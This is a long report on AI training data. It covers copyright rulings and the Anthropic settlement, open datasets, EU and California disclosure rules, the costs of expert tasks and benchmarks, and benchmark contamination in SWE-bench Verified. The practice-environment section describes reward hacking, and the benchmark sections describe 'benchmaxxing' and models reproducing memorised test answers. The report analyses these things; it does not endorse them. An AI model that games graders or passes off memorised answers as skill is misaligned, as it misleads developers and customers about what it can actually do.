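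The Third Circuit's ruling in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS was the first by an American appeals court on whether AI training can be fair use, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*, and lawyers disagree about how far it reaches. In *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, Madigan (2026) of the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, expects it to trouble the companies behind chatbots. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court was wrong to protect Westlaw's headnotes at all. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* notes that the judges stressed Ross's tool was not generative AI. A chatbot does not compete with a novel as directly as Ross competed with Westlaw, so the ruling is probably a greater danger to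 companies that train on news or reference works and then answer the same questions those works do.

Both California rulings of June 2025 favoured the AI company on training, but for different reasons. In the Anthropic case, Judge William Alsup found that training on books was fair use but that building a permanent library from pirate sites was not. In the Meta case, Judge Vince Chhabria thought training without permission would usually be unlawful, because models could flood the market with competing works. He ruled for Meta because the authors offered little evidence of such harm. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* (2026) points out that both decisions depended on the facts of each case.

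Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say* reported that thirteen authors suing Meta had asked for permission to appeal immediately, but Contreras's July summary lists no such appeal. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) saw judges starting to agree that training a general-purpose model is highly transformative, but disagreeing sharply about almost everything else. *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (Williams, 2026) still described the question as unsettled on 5 November.

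### The Anthropic settlement

Anthropic settled the authors' case before a trial could set damages for the pirated library, and a federal judge gave final approval on 20 July 2026. According to Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026), the company will pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of more than 482,000 books, and authors or publishers have claimed about 91 per cent of them. Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026) reported that it is the largest known settlement of an American copyright case and that the judge rejected objections that it was too small. Microsoft agreed to pay more per book, $5,000 a title, for HarperCollins books.

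Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies, and fewer than one in fourteen led to a payment. Many of the rest were duplicates or copies of works whose copyright was not registered in time.

The settlement suggests roughly what it could cost to publish a dataset that contains pirated books. In the earlier example, both companies expected a claim to cost $200 million. Suppose their dataset also included Books3, and a claim would cost $3,000 for each of its 197,000 books, or about $590 million in all. The chip seller would then publish only if the chance of a claim was below about 12 per cent, instead of 35 per cent. It would do better to remove the books and publish the rest, much as NVIDIA leaves out data it has no right to redistribute. The access seller would keep its dataset private even with no legal risk.

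None of the three judges had to decide whether a company may publish a dataset of other people's work. The closest question still before a court is whether Meta unlawfully distributed pirated books, as the authors suing it claim, when it downloaded them with BitTorrent, a file-sharing system in which people who download a file usually also send pieces of it to others. *LLM / Copyright*, an unsigned tracker of such cases, lists the next major hearing for 25 February 2027. Even if Meta wins, the ruling may cover only accidental sharing during a download, not putting a collection online for everyone.

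### Text that anyone may share

A company worried only about copyright could train on text that anyone may lawfully share, and then publish all of it. *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets* lists difficulties including unreliable ownership records, the cost of scanning paper documents, and the need for both legal and technical skill. At the time of the paper, nobody had trained a sizeable model this way. Two large collections of such text have since made it possible.

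| | Common Corpus | Common Pile |
|---|---|---|
| Maker | Pleias, a French start-up, with partners | EleutherAI, with universities and other partners |
| Released | November 2024 | June 2025 |
| Size | About 2 trillion tokens | 8 terabytes of text from 30 sources |
| Main contents | Old books and newspapers, government and legal documents, code, research papers | Research papers, code, government documents, old books, openly licensed web pages |
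| Models trained on it | Pleias 1.0, with 350 million to 3 billion parameters | Comma, two models with 7 billion parameters |

The Common Pile is the better test because EleutherAI compared its models with well-known ones. It trained one Comma model on 1 trillion tokens and another on 2 trillion, about as many as Meta used for the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 1 and Llama 2 respectively. Overall, the Comma models did about as well as the Llama models. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the 2-trillion-token model answered about 50 per cent of questions correctly, against about 46 per cent for Llama 2. It did much worse on HellaSwag, which asks a model to pick the sensible ending to a description of everyday events, scoring about 64 per cent against Llama 2's 77.

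The gap in everyday knowledge arises because people rarely attach a free licence to a recipe, a forum argument or an account of their holiday, and the collection has almost no recent novels or newspapers. The Common Pile is also mostly English. Common Corpus covers more languages, but its largest part comes from scanned books and newspapers whose copyright has expired, so it contains scanning errors and old-fashioned language. Pleias's models are small, which makes them weaker evidence of how capable a model trained on such text can be.

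Data that looks free to use may also be protected by copyright, either because someone posted another person's work under a free licence or because a court protects material that looks public. For example, American court opinions are in the public domain, but under the Ross ruling a commercial publisher's summaries of them are protected.

These collections show that a developer can avoid most of the copyright risk and still build a fairly good small model. But Llama 2 dates from 2023, and OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 10 trillion tokens of text, several times what either collection offers. A company trying to lead the market would fall behind if it trained only on these collections. The law therefore stops a leading company from publishing its whole dataset, even if it wanted to.

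Copyright law does not stop a developer from publishing part of its training data. Leading developers train partly on government documents, Wikipedia and openly licensed code, and they could release their cleaned versions with hardly any copyright risk. NVIDIA and Ai2 release such text. OpenAI and Anthropic have not released theirs, although Pleias reports that Anthropic uses Common Corpus, an open dataset that Pleias publishes. Competition could explain this, because much of the skill in preparing training data is in the cleaning. The companies may also see nothing to gain from publishing.

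### The European summary rule

A public summary of training data doesn't distribute anyone's work, so its only risk is that it reveals the copying. Companies' responses to a requirement to write one offer a second way to separate the effects of law and competition.

The European Union's rule has applied to new general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, and models already on the market have until August 2027. The Commission's template asks for:

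- the approximate amount of text, images, audio and video
- the names of large public datasets
- whether the developer licensed data from copyright holders
- the names of the developer's crawlers and when they ran
- the top 10 per cent of the websites they visited, ranked by how much content they took
- whether the developer used customers' data or synthetic data
- what it did to respect copyright owners' objections

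At first the largest companies ignored the rule. In March 2026 Blankvoort and colleagues could find only five summaries to assess. Four passed, including Hugging Face's for SmolLM, and Microsoft's for its Phi model failed. OpenAI, Google and xAI had published none. The Commission could not yet fine anyone, and Blankvoort and colleagues suspected that companies were taking advantage of this to disclose as little as possible.

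The Commission gained that power on 2 August 2026. It can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. That month the AI Accountability Lab had 39 summaries to assess and counted 20 still missing. The increase from five summaries to 39 suggests that the approaching fines had an effect, although companies also released many new models in those months.

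The summaries still leave out the websites that providers crawl, although the template asks for the main ones. Either law or competition could explain this, because a list of websites would show publishers that a company had copied their articles and show rivals where to look for good text.

Dataset size is better for distinguishing legal from competitive motives, because disclosing it gives authors no grounds to sue. Most companies in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index scored zero on the size and make-up of their data, which mainly interest competitors. AI21 Labs also scored zero on these, even though it did well on how it acquired its data, the subject most likely to raise legal concerns.

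### California's law and xAI's challenge

California's AB 2013 requires developers to post a summary of the training data on their websites for any generative AI system they have released to Californians since the start of 2022. The summary must cover twelve topics, including the data's sources and licences, the number of data points (at least as a range), the dates of collection, and whether the data includes personal information or copyrighted material (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*).

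OpenAI and xAI have both posted vague summaries under the law, naming broad categories such as public internet data and user data. OpenAI adds that it began collecting data around 2018. An illustrator could not learn from either summary whether the company had trained on a particular drawing, and the law does not require the company to disclose that.

AB 2013 sets no penalty. Lawmakers expected the state to enforce it through California's Unfair Competition Law, and the state's Justice Department has asked for money to do so. That law caps penalties at $2,500 per violation, according to *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026). If a court counted a missing summary as one violation, the penalty would be smaller than Anthropic's payment for a single book.

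xAI nevertheless went to court to block the law. It argues that California is forcing it to speak, which the First Amendment restricts, that the law is too vague, and that it takes the company's trade secrets without compensation. A trade secret is valuable information that its owner keeps confidential, and publication destroys the protection. In its latest written argument, xAI told the court that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what data to collect.

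The state replies that the summaries are ordinary product information and that xAI has not identified any particular secret it would have to reveal. Judge Jesus Bernal refused on 4 March 2026 to suspend the law while the case continues, because he thought xAI was unlikely to win. xAI appealed, and three judges heard arguments on 18 November. One of them, Danielle Forrest, asked the state's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had published no decision by 28 November, and the law remains in force.

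xAI's case is the most direct statement any company has made of the competitive motive. But xAI would have to make this argument whatever its real reason was, because a company can claim constitutional protection for a trade secret but cannot ask a judge to block a law because the summary might help authors sue. Still, xAI withholds more than copyright would require. It scored zero on both data topics in the transparency index, including the question about data size.

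### Why disclosure often misses its aims

Shen and colleagues argue that laws like these seldom achieve what their supporters want, and they describe three gaps.

A disclosure law may require less information than its aim calls for. A company can describe its training data, offer a service that answers whether a given text is in it, release a sample, or give full access. An author who wants to know whether a company used a book needs at least the lookup service, but both the European rule and AB 2013 require only a description. If courts decide that training is fair use, even a perfect lookup would give the author no right to payment.

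The second gap is enforcement. Shen and colleagues compare the summaries with nutrition labels on American food, which often inspire proposals for AI disclosure. In 1994 the government tested random products and found that 48 per cent misstated their vitamin A and C content. It later stopped random testing and won only two court orders against misleading labels between 1998 and 2008. The summaries are harder to check than vitamin content, which a laboratory can measure, because a regulator who has only the finished model cannot reliably tell what data went into it.

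An honest summary can also give copyright owners the evidence they need to sue, so a developer may find it cheaper to break the disclosure law than to obey it. Europe's fines reduce that incentive more than California's do. A company with €20 billion in annual turnover could be fined €600 million for a poor summary, which is closer to the cost of a copyright settlement.

The third gap is that disclosure does not necessarily change what developers do or what the public understands. A reader who learns that a model was trained on "publicly available internet data" has no practical way to use that information.

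Shen and colleagues are right that authors get little from a broad description of training data. Researchers and smaller developers can get more, because they can use the name of a public dataset to find and download it. The laws do more to show why companies keep their data secret than to end the secrecy. Companies that must describe their data but not release it still disclose as little as they can, even about facts that carry no legal risk.

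### How much each cause explains

The two causes matter to different degrees for different kinds of data.

| Kind of data | Main legal obstacle to publishing it | Would a seller of model access publish it without that obstacle? |
|---|---|---|
| Size and proportions of the training mix | None | It could already, and usually does not |
| Government documents and openly licensed code | Very small | It could already, and usually does not |
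| Filtered web pages | Copyright, though few pages qualify for large awards | Probably not, because rivals could use the filtering |
| Recent books and news archives | Copyright, or the terms of a licence | Probably not, because rivals would have to pay for them |
| Customers' conversations and commissioned examples | Privacy law and contracts | No, because rivals can hardly replace them |

Competition is enough to explain why companies that sell access to models keep their training data secret. They withhold even the facts and texts in the first two rows, though copyright gives them no reason to. OpenAI also stopped describing its data before authors sued it over books, although programmers had already sued it over code.

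For those who want to publish, the law matters more than competition. Books3 disappeared from its host because of copyright. EleutherAI spent years assembling a legally safer collection, which still lacks most modern books and journalism. LAION distributes links to images instead of the images themselves. Hugging Face, Ai2 and NVIDIA have all published trillions of tokens of copied web pages without waiting for court approval. Legal risk therefore does not stop a determined publisher, but it limits what goes into the data.

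Meta falls between the two groups. The lawsuits best explain its first retreat, but now that it is competing to build a leading model, winning in court would no longer be enough to persuade it to publish its training data.

A final ruling on training would change less than either side hopes. If copyright owners win, companies will buy more licences, which usually forbid publishing the data. If AI companies win, they will be free to train on copied text but not necessarily to distribute it. A right for researchers to share copied text with one another would do more for open data. European law already lets research organisations copy protected works for analysis and store the copies securely, but gives them no general right to publish those copies. Extending the law to allow such sharing would most help groups such as Ai2 and LAION, which already want to publish.

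## Whether a small budget can still build data that matters

A right to share copied text would help groups such as Ai2 and LAION, but it would not fund the writing of new data. ImageNet's makers could rely on research grants because each label cost a fraction of a cent. A university group could not repeat the project in the same way now, because Mechanical Turk, the marketplace where the ImageNet team hired its labellers, closed permanently on 30 September 2026 (Amazon, *Mechanical Turk is no longer available*, 2026).

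The closure matters less than it would have in 2009. Other marketplaces remain, and AI models can now sort most photographs themselves. Developers are short of examples of work that their models still do badly. Those usually have to come from people who do the work well, and they charge by the hour.

### What experts charge

Commissioned data is made to order for an AI company, often by paid experts. An accountant or a lawyer might design a task, write a full solution and list the points a good answer must cover. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026), published by the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that such contracts usually last at least three months and that some experts also grade models' answers.

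Mechanical Turk tasks typically paid a few cents, according to FlowingData. AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* (2026) drew on 3,262 advertised rates for AI training work and put the median at $50 an hour on 5 December 2026, with typical rates from $35 to $150. Mercor, one of the largest suppliers, paid its contractors an average of $95 an hour, by its own account in *Inside the meteoric rise of Mercor*.

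Recruiters offer some specialists far more. In October 2026 they were offering civil rights attorneys $400 an hour, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). Rates also vary widely for similar work. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* found that in law, medicine and finance the best-paying platform advertised $300 an hour and the worst-paying $24. These are rates for open jobs, so they show what a buyer must offer but not how many hours of work people get.

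### How a practice environment works

Experts also write tasks for practice environments, which are simulated workplaces where a model learns by trial and reward. In January 2026 Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in this business for Epoch AI's newsletter. Training works roughly as follows:

1. The developer gives the model a task, such as summarising sales by region in a copy of a spreadsheet program, and a set of actions, such as clicking buttons and filling in cells.
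2. The model attempts the task many times.
3. A grader, usually a program or another AI model, scores each attempt, perhaps by comparing the finished table with a correct one.
4. The developer adjusts the model's parameters to make the successful approaches more likely.

The model learns from the difference between good and bad attempts, so it learns nothing from a task it always fails or always completes. Several interviewees wanted the model to succeed at least 2 or 3 per cent of the time. One suggested dropping a task once the model succeeds about 70 per cent of the time. Task writers therefore have to keep producing harder tasks as models improve.

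The grader also has to be hard to game. In reward hacking, a model earns a high score without doing the work, for example by finding a later version of a program that already contains the fix it was asked to make. Builders usually need many rounds of testing to close such loopholes. One founder told Barber and Denain that finding experts "isn't that hard" but that managing them and checking their work is.

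A copy of an ordinary website costs about $20,000, and a faithful copy of a complex product such as the messaging service Slack can cost about $300,000. Each task usually costs another $200 to $2,000. Two founders said exclusive rights cost four to five times the ordinary price. Kourabi and Patel report that most specialist environment companies sell under exclusive contracts, so a university often could not buy the same material even if it had the money.

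Companies accept these prices partly because training is expensive too. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* assumes that a model will soon write 500,000 tokens per attempt, at $15 per million tokens, and make 64 attempts at each task, for a total of $480 per task. If the developer uses the task in five training runs, the computing costs $2,400, which is more than most tasks cost to write. Mechanize sells tasks, so it benefits if carefully made ones look like good value. On the same assumptions, a university group would pay $480,000 just to measure the difficulty of 1,000 tasks, with 64 attempts at each.

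### Who buys the data

AI companies spent more than $10 billion on data in 2025, and about five firms accounted for most of it, according to rough estimates from investors and industry insiders in *Feeding the machine*, an article in The Verge. In September that year, The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on practice environments over the following year. That is still modest compared with the cost of computing. Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI will spend about $19 billion on research computing in 2026.

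Most of the money goes through a few suppliers, and their revenue figures are outside estimates. The Handshake figure comes from Asplund's analysis for Sacra, *$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs*.

| Supplier | Estimated revenue | Date | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercor | $3 billion, annualised | End of October 2026 | Sacra |
| Handshake | $1.1 billion, annualised | April 2026 | Asplund |
| Surge AI | Close to $1 billion, annualised | January 2026 | Kourabi and Patel |
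| Scale AI | Over $1.4 billion | Whole of 2024 | Kourabi and Patel |

Sacra estimates that Mercor's annualised revenue grew from $1 million at the end of 2023 to $760 million at the end of 2025. Scale's figure dates from before Meta bought almost half of the company. After that purchase, several of Meta's rivals stopped ordering from Scale so that Meta could not see what data they wanted.

These totals include the money that suppliers pass on to experts. Mercor pays about two thirds of its revenue to contractors, according to 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿*, a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was $614 million, about 91 per cent of it from companies that develop large AI models. On 10 November investors put in $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, as Foody (2026) announced in *Organizing human intelligence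 for the entire economy*. One of them was NVIDIA, the largest commercial publisher of open data, which therefore owns part of a company that deals mostly in private data.

### Pricing a thousand expert tasks

The following example prices 1,000 tasks at Mercor's rate of $95 an hour. The number of hours is a modest assumption, since professionals needed about seven hours just to complete an average GDPval task.

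| Work on one draft task | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One expert writes the task, a solution and a scoring guide | 6 | $570 |
| Another expert attempts the task without seeing the solution | 2 | $190 |
| A reviewer compares the two solutions and corrects the guide | 1 | $95 |
| **Total** | **9** | **$855** |

If a quarter of the drafts fail review because the question is ambiguous or the solution is wrong, the group needs 1,333 drafts to get 1,000 good tasks, and pays $1.14 million, or $1,140 per good task. Hiring through a supplier that keeps a third of the price would raise the total to $1.71 million, or $1,710 per good task. Both per-task costs are within the $200 to $2,000 range that Barber and Denain's interviewees reported.

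A million Mechanical Turk labels at five cents each would have cost $50,000. The thousand expert tasks cost about 23 times as much, for a thousandth as many items. Buying them from a supplier would cost nearly $2 million, the upper estimate for all of ImageNet's labels.

At the median rate of $50 an hour, the thousand tasks would cost $600,000, and at the $400 an hour offered to civil rights attorneys they would cost $4.8 million. In recent years, the US National Science Foundation's small grants in computer science have been worth up to $600,000 over three years, so even at the median rate the tasks would use up the largest of these grants and leave nothing for students or computers.

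A benchmark needs far fewer tasks than a training set. Two hundred tasks, close to the number OpenAI published from GDPval, would cost $228,000 at $1,140 each. DeepSeek trained one of its models on 24,667 coding tasks, which would have cost about $28 million at that price. A university can therefore afford to commission a good test in one subject, but not the training data for a whole profession.

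### What it costs to build a benchmark

Some benchmark makers have kept costs down by offering contributors recognition as well as money. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI published Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult academic questions, in January 2025. They offered a $500,000 prize pool, with $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. The finished exam has 2,500 questions, so the prizes averaged $200 per question.

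Most of the accepted questions won no money. Their writers became co-authors of the paper, along with nearly a thousand other people, and academics value that more than lawyers would. The prize pool also does not include the organisers' salaries or the work of the reviewers, who chose from about 13,000 questions that the leading models had failed to answer.

FrontierMath's cost is not public. One outside estimate put it between $400,000 and $2 million, based on job advertisements that offered mathematicians $300 to $1,000 per problem and a project leader about $100,000 for seven months. The estimate assumed about 1,000 problems, but OpenAI commissioned only 300 in the first round. With 300 problems and the lowest fees, the same method gives about $190,000. These are guesses about the direct costs, and $1,000 is low pay for a mathematician who spent days on a single problem.

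The prizes and fees for two of the best-known expert benchmarks probably cost between a few hundred thousand dollars and a couple of million. A single professor would struggle to raise that much, but a charity could easily afford it.

### What it costs to run one

Running a benchmark used to be almost free by comparison. A model that answers multiple-choice questions produces little text, and researchers found that they could greatly shorten many such tests. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*, by Ghosh, Mai and colleagues, describes one project that cut a test from 14,000 questions to 100 and still came within about 2 per cent of the full result.

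Models that reason at length before they answer cost more to test. In 2025 the testing firm Artificial Analysis spent $2,767 testing OpenAI's o1 on seven benchmarks and $109 on the older GPT-4o, according to *Benchmarking Costs Climb*. During the tests, o1 generated more than 44 million tokens and GPT-4o about 5.5 million.

Agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, cost even more to test. The Princeton-led Holistic Agent Leaderboard spent about $40,000 testing nine models on nine benchmarks, in 21,730 attempts. That averages about $1.84 per attempt, but costs varied widely, and a single run of an expensive model on one benchmark could cost $2,829.

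One attempt per task is also a weak measure of an agent, because the same agent may succeed on one try and fail on the next. In one customer-service benchmark, an agent scored 60 per cent on a single attempt but only 25 per cent when it had to succeed eight times in a row. Ghosh and colleagues calculate that repeating the leaderboard's tests eight times would raise the bill to about $320,000. Shortening the tests cuts the cost by a factor of at most 3.5 for agents, compared with 100 or more for simple questions.

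Spending more doesn't reliably produce a better score. On a set of web-browsing tasks, one agent cost $1,577 and got 40 per cent right, while another cost $171 and got 42 per cent. A university group could save a lot of money by choosing cheaper software around the model, though it would be testing a different agent from the one companies advertise.

The group that builds a benchmark does not have to pay for every test. If AI companies want their scores to appear on it, they will run their own models at their own expense. But the public then depends on the companies' measurements instead of independent ones. Ghosh and colleagues expect outside testing to become partial, or to disappear in places, unless someone subsidises it.

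### Filtering what is already public

Small groups do best when they use data that already exists, as the volunteers who built The Pile did. IBM spent $4 million processing the data for its small Granite model, but a group that needs data on only one subject can spend far less.

Researchers from Toronto, Cambridge and Princeton built OpenWebMath, released in 2023, without needing anyone to write new mathematics. They used a good method of finding pages containing mathematics in Common Crawl, and kept 14.7 billion tokens, about a thousandth the size of FineWeb. Small models trained on it did better at mathematics than models trained on more than twenty times as much general text.

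Public computer code can supply practice tasks in a similar way. Kourabi and Patel describe a method that starts with about 450,000 proposed changes to open-source programs on GitHub. Software selects the changes that fixed a described problem and came with tests. An AI model then works out how to install each program, and the tests run before and after the fix. If a test fails before the fix and passes afterwards, the problem becomes a task and the test is used to grade solutions. Fewer than one in twenty of the proposed changes became tasks, but the method produced 21,336 tasks without an expert having to write them.

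When researchers run out of suitable bug fixes, they can add the bugs themselves. SWE-smith, a project led by Stanford researchers, uses programs and AI models to insert bugs into working code and keeps those that break at least one existing test. In 2025 the team published about 50,000 tasks from only 128 codebases. This works because software comes with its own tests. Nursing plans and legal briefs have no equivalent, so these cheap methods favour coding, which already has more practice data than any other field except perhaps mathematics.

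### Which models write the open data

An AI model can also write the examples. In March 2023 a Stanford group made Alpaca, one of the first low-cost chatbots, by training one model on 52,000 instructions and answers written by another, from OpenAI. This method is called distillation. The data cost less than $500, or about a cent per example, which brought the price of an answer back down to that of a Mechanical Turk task.

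Voronoi's *Open models' training data went from 82% American in 2023* (2026) examined 27 widely used open post-training datasets and counted the rows written by each country's models.

| Year of release | Main source of the synthetic data |
|---|---|
| 2023 | American models, 82 per cent, mostly OpenAI's GPT family |
| 2024 | American and European models |
| 2025 | Chinese models, 98 per cent, mainly DeepSeek's and Alibaba's |

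The percentages are rough because one or two large releases supply most of each year's rows, and a row may hold anything from a short instruction to a long chain of reasoning. Without NVIDIA's dataset, the largest of 2025, the Chinese share of rows is 88 per cent. The Chinese share of datasets is nine out of eleven, which supports the same conclusion.

DeepSeek-R1 caused most of the change. DeepSeek released it in January 2025 with open weights and let users see its full reasoning, whereas OpenAI showed only a summary of its o1 model's reasoning. R1 was therefore an obvious source for dataset makers who wanted examples of step-by-step thinking.

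Another university-led project, s1, made this switch. Early in 2025 its researchers selected 1,000 difficult questions, collected a Google model's reasoning on each, and trained an open Alibaba model on the results. Training took 26 minutes on 16 chips and cost well under $100. They soon replaced Google's reasoning with DeepSeek-R1's, and the new version did better.

A model trained this way mostly learns to reproduce its teacher model's abilities and mistakes. Where a program can check the answers, as in mathematics and coding, researchers can discard the wrong ones, and the remaining answers may be better than the teacher's average output. But people still have to supply solutions to tasks that no available model can do, which is why the largest companies keep paying experts.

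### The terms that forbid copying a rival

By 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all barred customers from using their models' output to develop competing models. The Stanford team limited Alpaca to academic research, partly because of OpenAI's rule.

Such a rule is a contract, so it binds only the customer who accepted it. A researcher who downloads a dataset that someone else produced with GPT-4 has not agreed to it. OpenAI would also struggle to use copyright law, because American law does not protect text that has no human author. In practice, it can close the customer's account or sue for breach of contract.

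It is unclear whether a university model competes with a commercial one. A small model for studying how errors spread almost certainly does not, but the data used to build it could help a start-up build a cheap rival, and the publisher cannot control who downloads it. A cautious university lawyer may therefore block publication of the data even when the research is allowed.

Open weights avoid much of this difficulty. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, one of the most permissive in software, and explicitly allowed others to use its output to train their own models. Meta's early Llama licences forbade using output to improve other language models. Meta relaxed that rule in 2024 but required developers to put "Llama" at the start of the new model's name. A dataset maker still has to check each model's licence, as NVIDIA's warning about Alibaba's and DeepSeek's terms shows.

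Open post-training data therefore depends on companies that are willing to release strong models. If DeepSeek and Alibaba stopped releasing them, researchers could keep using the weights they already had, but their synthetic data would stop improving while closed models kept improving.

### What a university can still make

Most universities can't afford to build copies of commercial software, create thousands of tasks across many professions, or repeatedly test the most expensive agents. The copies may get cheaper now that AI models write so much code, but a researcher at one laboratory warned Barber and Denain that people already produce many buggy imitations that are useless for training. Prime Intellect, a start-up, publishes practice environments for free and pays outsiders to build more, so universities can use some of those.

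Universities can draw on the expertise of their own staff and students, which AI companies must buy. Doctors at a medical school or lawyers in a law faculty may contribute their time in exchange for authorship. If 100 contributors each gave nine hours, a group could write 100 reviewed tasks without paying a supplier. Even if a quarter of the tasks failed, the remaining 75 would form a small benchmark that could still detect large differences between models.

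The group would still have to choose its subject well. Foody counts more than 800 occupations in the United States alone that involve work nobody has tested models on. Suppliers will cover the well-paid occupations first. A university has a better chance with subjects that have few paying customers, such as school teaching in a regional language or the care of a rare disease. ImageNet also began with something that companies had not bothered to collect, and large companies started using it only after outsiders had shown that it was useful.

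## How long a public benchmark stays useful

A public benchmark can lose its value as a measure even though the file lasts, and this now happens quickly. ImageNet's organisers ran their contest for seven years before stopping it. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a programming test, in February 2026 and withdrew the recommendation in July.

### How publication uses up a test

Once a benchmark is public, its questions and answers spread to web pages and code collections, and developers who gather text from those places train on them. This contamination can happen without anyone intending it. Suppose a model has memorised the answers to some share of a benchmark's tasks, spread evenly over the easy and hard ones. Its score will then be:

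**score = skill × (1 − memorised share) + memorised share**

A model that can solve 60 per cent of a benchmark's tasks by skill, and has memorised 18 per cent of the answers, scores about 67 per cent. It outscores a model that can solve 65 per cent and has memorised nothing, so a customer who relies on the scores buys the weaker model.

Developers can also tune a model to a test without copying any answers, by training it on similar tasks and keeping the version that scores best. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) describes the extreme case, "benchmaxxing", in which developers pursue high scores while their models lag in the skill the test is meant to measure.

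A benchmark also becomes less useful when models honestly improve. According to *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026), the easiest questions stop being informative first, because every good model answers them correctly. If all the leading models solve the same 90 questions out of 100, their ranking depends on the other ten, and one lucky guess can change it. Researchers call a benchmark saturated when the best models are close to the highest score they can reach.

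### How SWE-bench works

SWE-bench, released in 2023, tests whether a model can repair real software. Its 2,294 tasks come from the public GitHub records of 12 open-source Python projects and were built in much the same way as the practice tasks made from GitHub code. Each one starts from a reported problem, known as an issue, that a programmer has fixed and written tests for. The model gets the text of the issue and the code as it was before the fix, and edits the code without seeing the tests. The edited code must then pass all the new tests, along with older ones that check that everything else still works.

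Using existing fixes made the benchmark cheap to build. But the programmers had written their tests to check one fix, and other correct fixes could fail them. In one task, the issue described a setting that had no effect. The hidden test required the repaired code to show a warning with the exact wording the programmers had agreed on in a discussion the model could not see.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes that example. OpenAI asked 93 software developers to screen 1,699 of the tasks, with three people checking each one. It dropped any task in which at least one reviewer found a serious fault, which removed 68.3 per cent of the 1,699. Reviewers had flagged unfair tests in 61.1 per cent and vague descriptions in 38.3 per cent, with many tasks in both groups. OpenAI chose 500 of the remaining tasks and called them SWE-bench Verified.

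GPT-4o's best score rose from 16 per cent on the original benchmark to 33.2 per cent on the new one. The new set had a larger share of easy tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, so part of the gain came from removing unfair tasks. OpenAI warned at the time that models trained on internet text had probably seen some of the tasks.

### The February 2026 audit

By February 2026 the best score on SWE-bench Verified was 80.9 per cent, only six points higher than six months earlier. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the company examined 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and they found serious faults in 59.4 per cent:

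- In 35.5 per cent, the tests were too narrow and rejected correct solutions. One test looked for a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the issue never mentioned.
- In 18.8 per cent, the tests were too wide and checked for work that the issue did not request. One programmer had fixed three problems at once, and the task described only one of them.
- The other 5.1 per cent had various other faults.

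OpenAI had picked tasks that its model found difficult, so the 59.4 per cent share of faulty tasks does not apply to the whole benchmark. The faulty tasks it found number about 82 of the 500, or 16 per cent, which is still more than the earlier Epoch AI estimate of 5 to 10 per cent given in *SWE-bench Verified*. A model that solved every sound task and none of the 82 faulty ones would score about 84 per cent, so the leading models had little room left to improve.

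OpenAI then looked for memorised answers. It gave GPT-5 the description, correct fix and tests for each task, and had it prompt three other models for up to 15 turns, adapting its prompts to their replies. A separate AI judge recorded how much task-specific information each model produced. For the strongest cases, OpenAI also checked that GPT-5's prompts had not revealed the answer.

All three models had memorized parts of some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the new line of code from one fix when given only the task's identification number. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reproduced the exact condition that another fix had added. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of these, the hidden test required an option that the issue didn't mention, and the model's reasoning showed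 that it had memorized the option from a later version of the software.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to do the same.

### How to detect a memorised answer

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, estimated how much of SWE-bench Verified the models remembered, which OpenAI had not done. They revealed each issue to a model a little at a time, and human experts noted any details in its replies that it had not yet been shown. Every model they tested showed signs of leaked knowledge on more than 65 per cent of the tasks, and recalled the fix or the tests on more than 18 per cent.

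The first figure includes weak evidence, since a model that knows a popular project well might name the right file without having seen the fix. The second is harder to explain unless the model had seen the fix.

Chen and colleagues also measured how much familiarity helps. They disguised the code by renaming its parts (`QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`), changing the order within files and rewriting some passages, without changing what the program did. The success rates of the four models they tested were 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points lower on the disguised tasks. On tasks created after the models' release, the same disguise did not lower the success rate, although the models needed more steps. Familiarity, rather than added difficulty, therefore probably accounted for most of the drop.

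*E2E-SWE* (2026) has models build whole programs that already exist on GitHub and measures how much of each model's code matches the original in runs of 12 tokens. For Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Opus 4.8, more than half of the code matched on 24 to 30 tasks, while eight other models did not reach half on any task. The benchmark dates from September 2026, but the programs it uses are older, so even a new test can contain answers that models saw in training.

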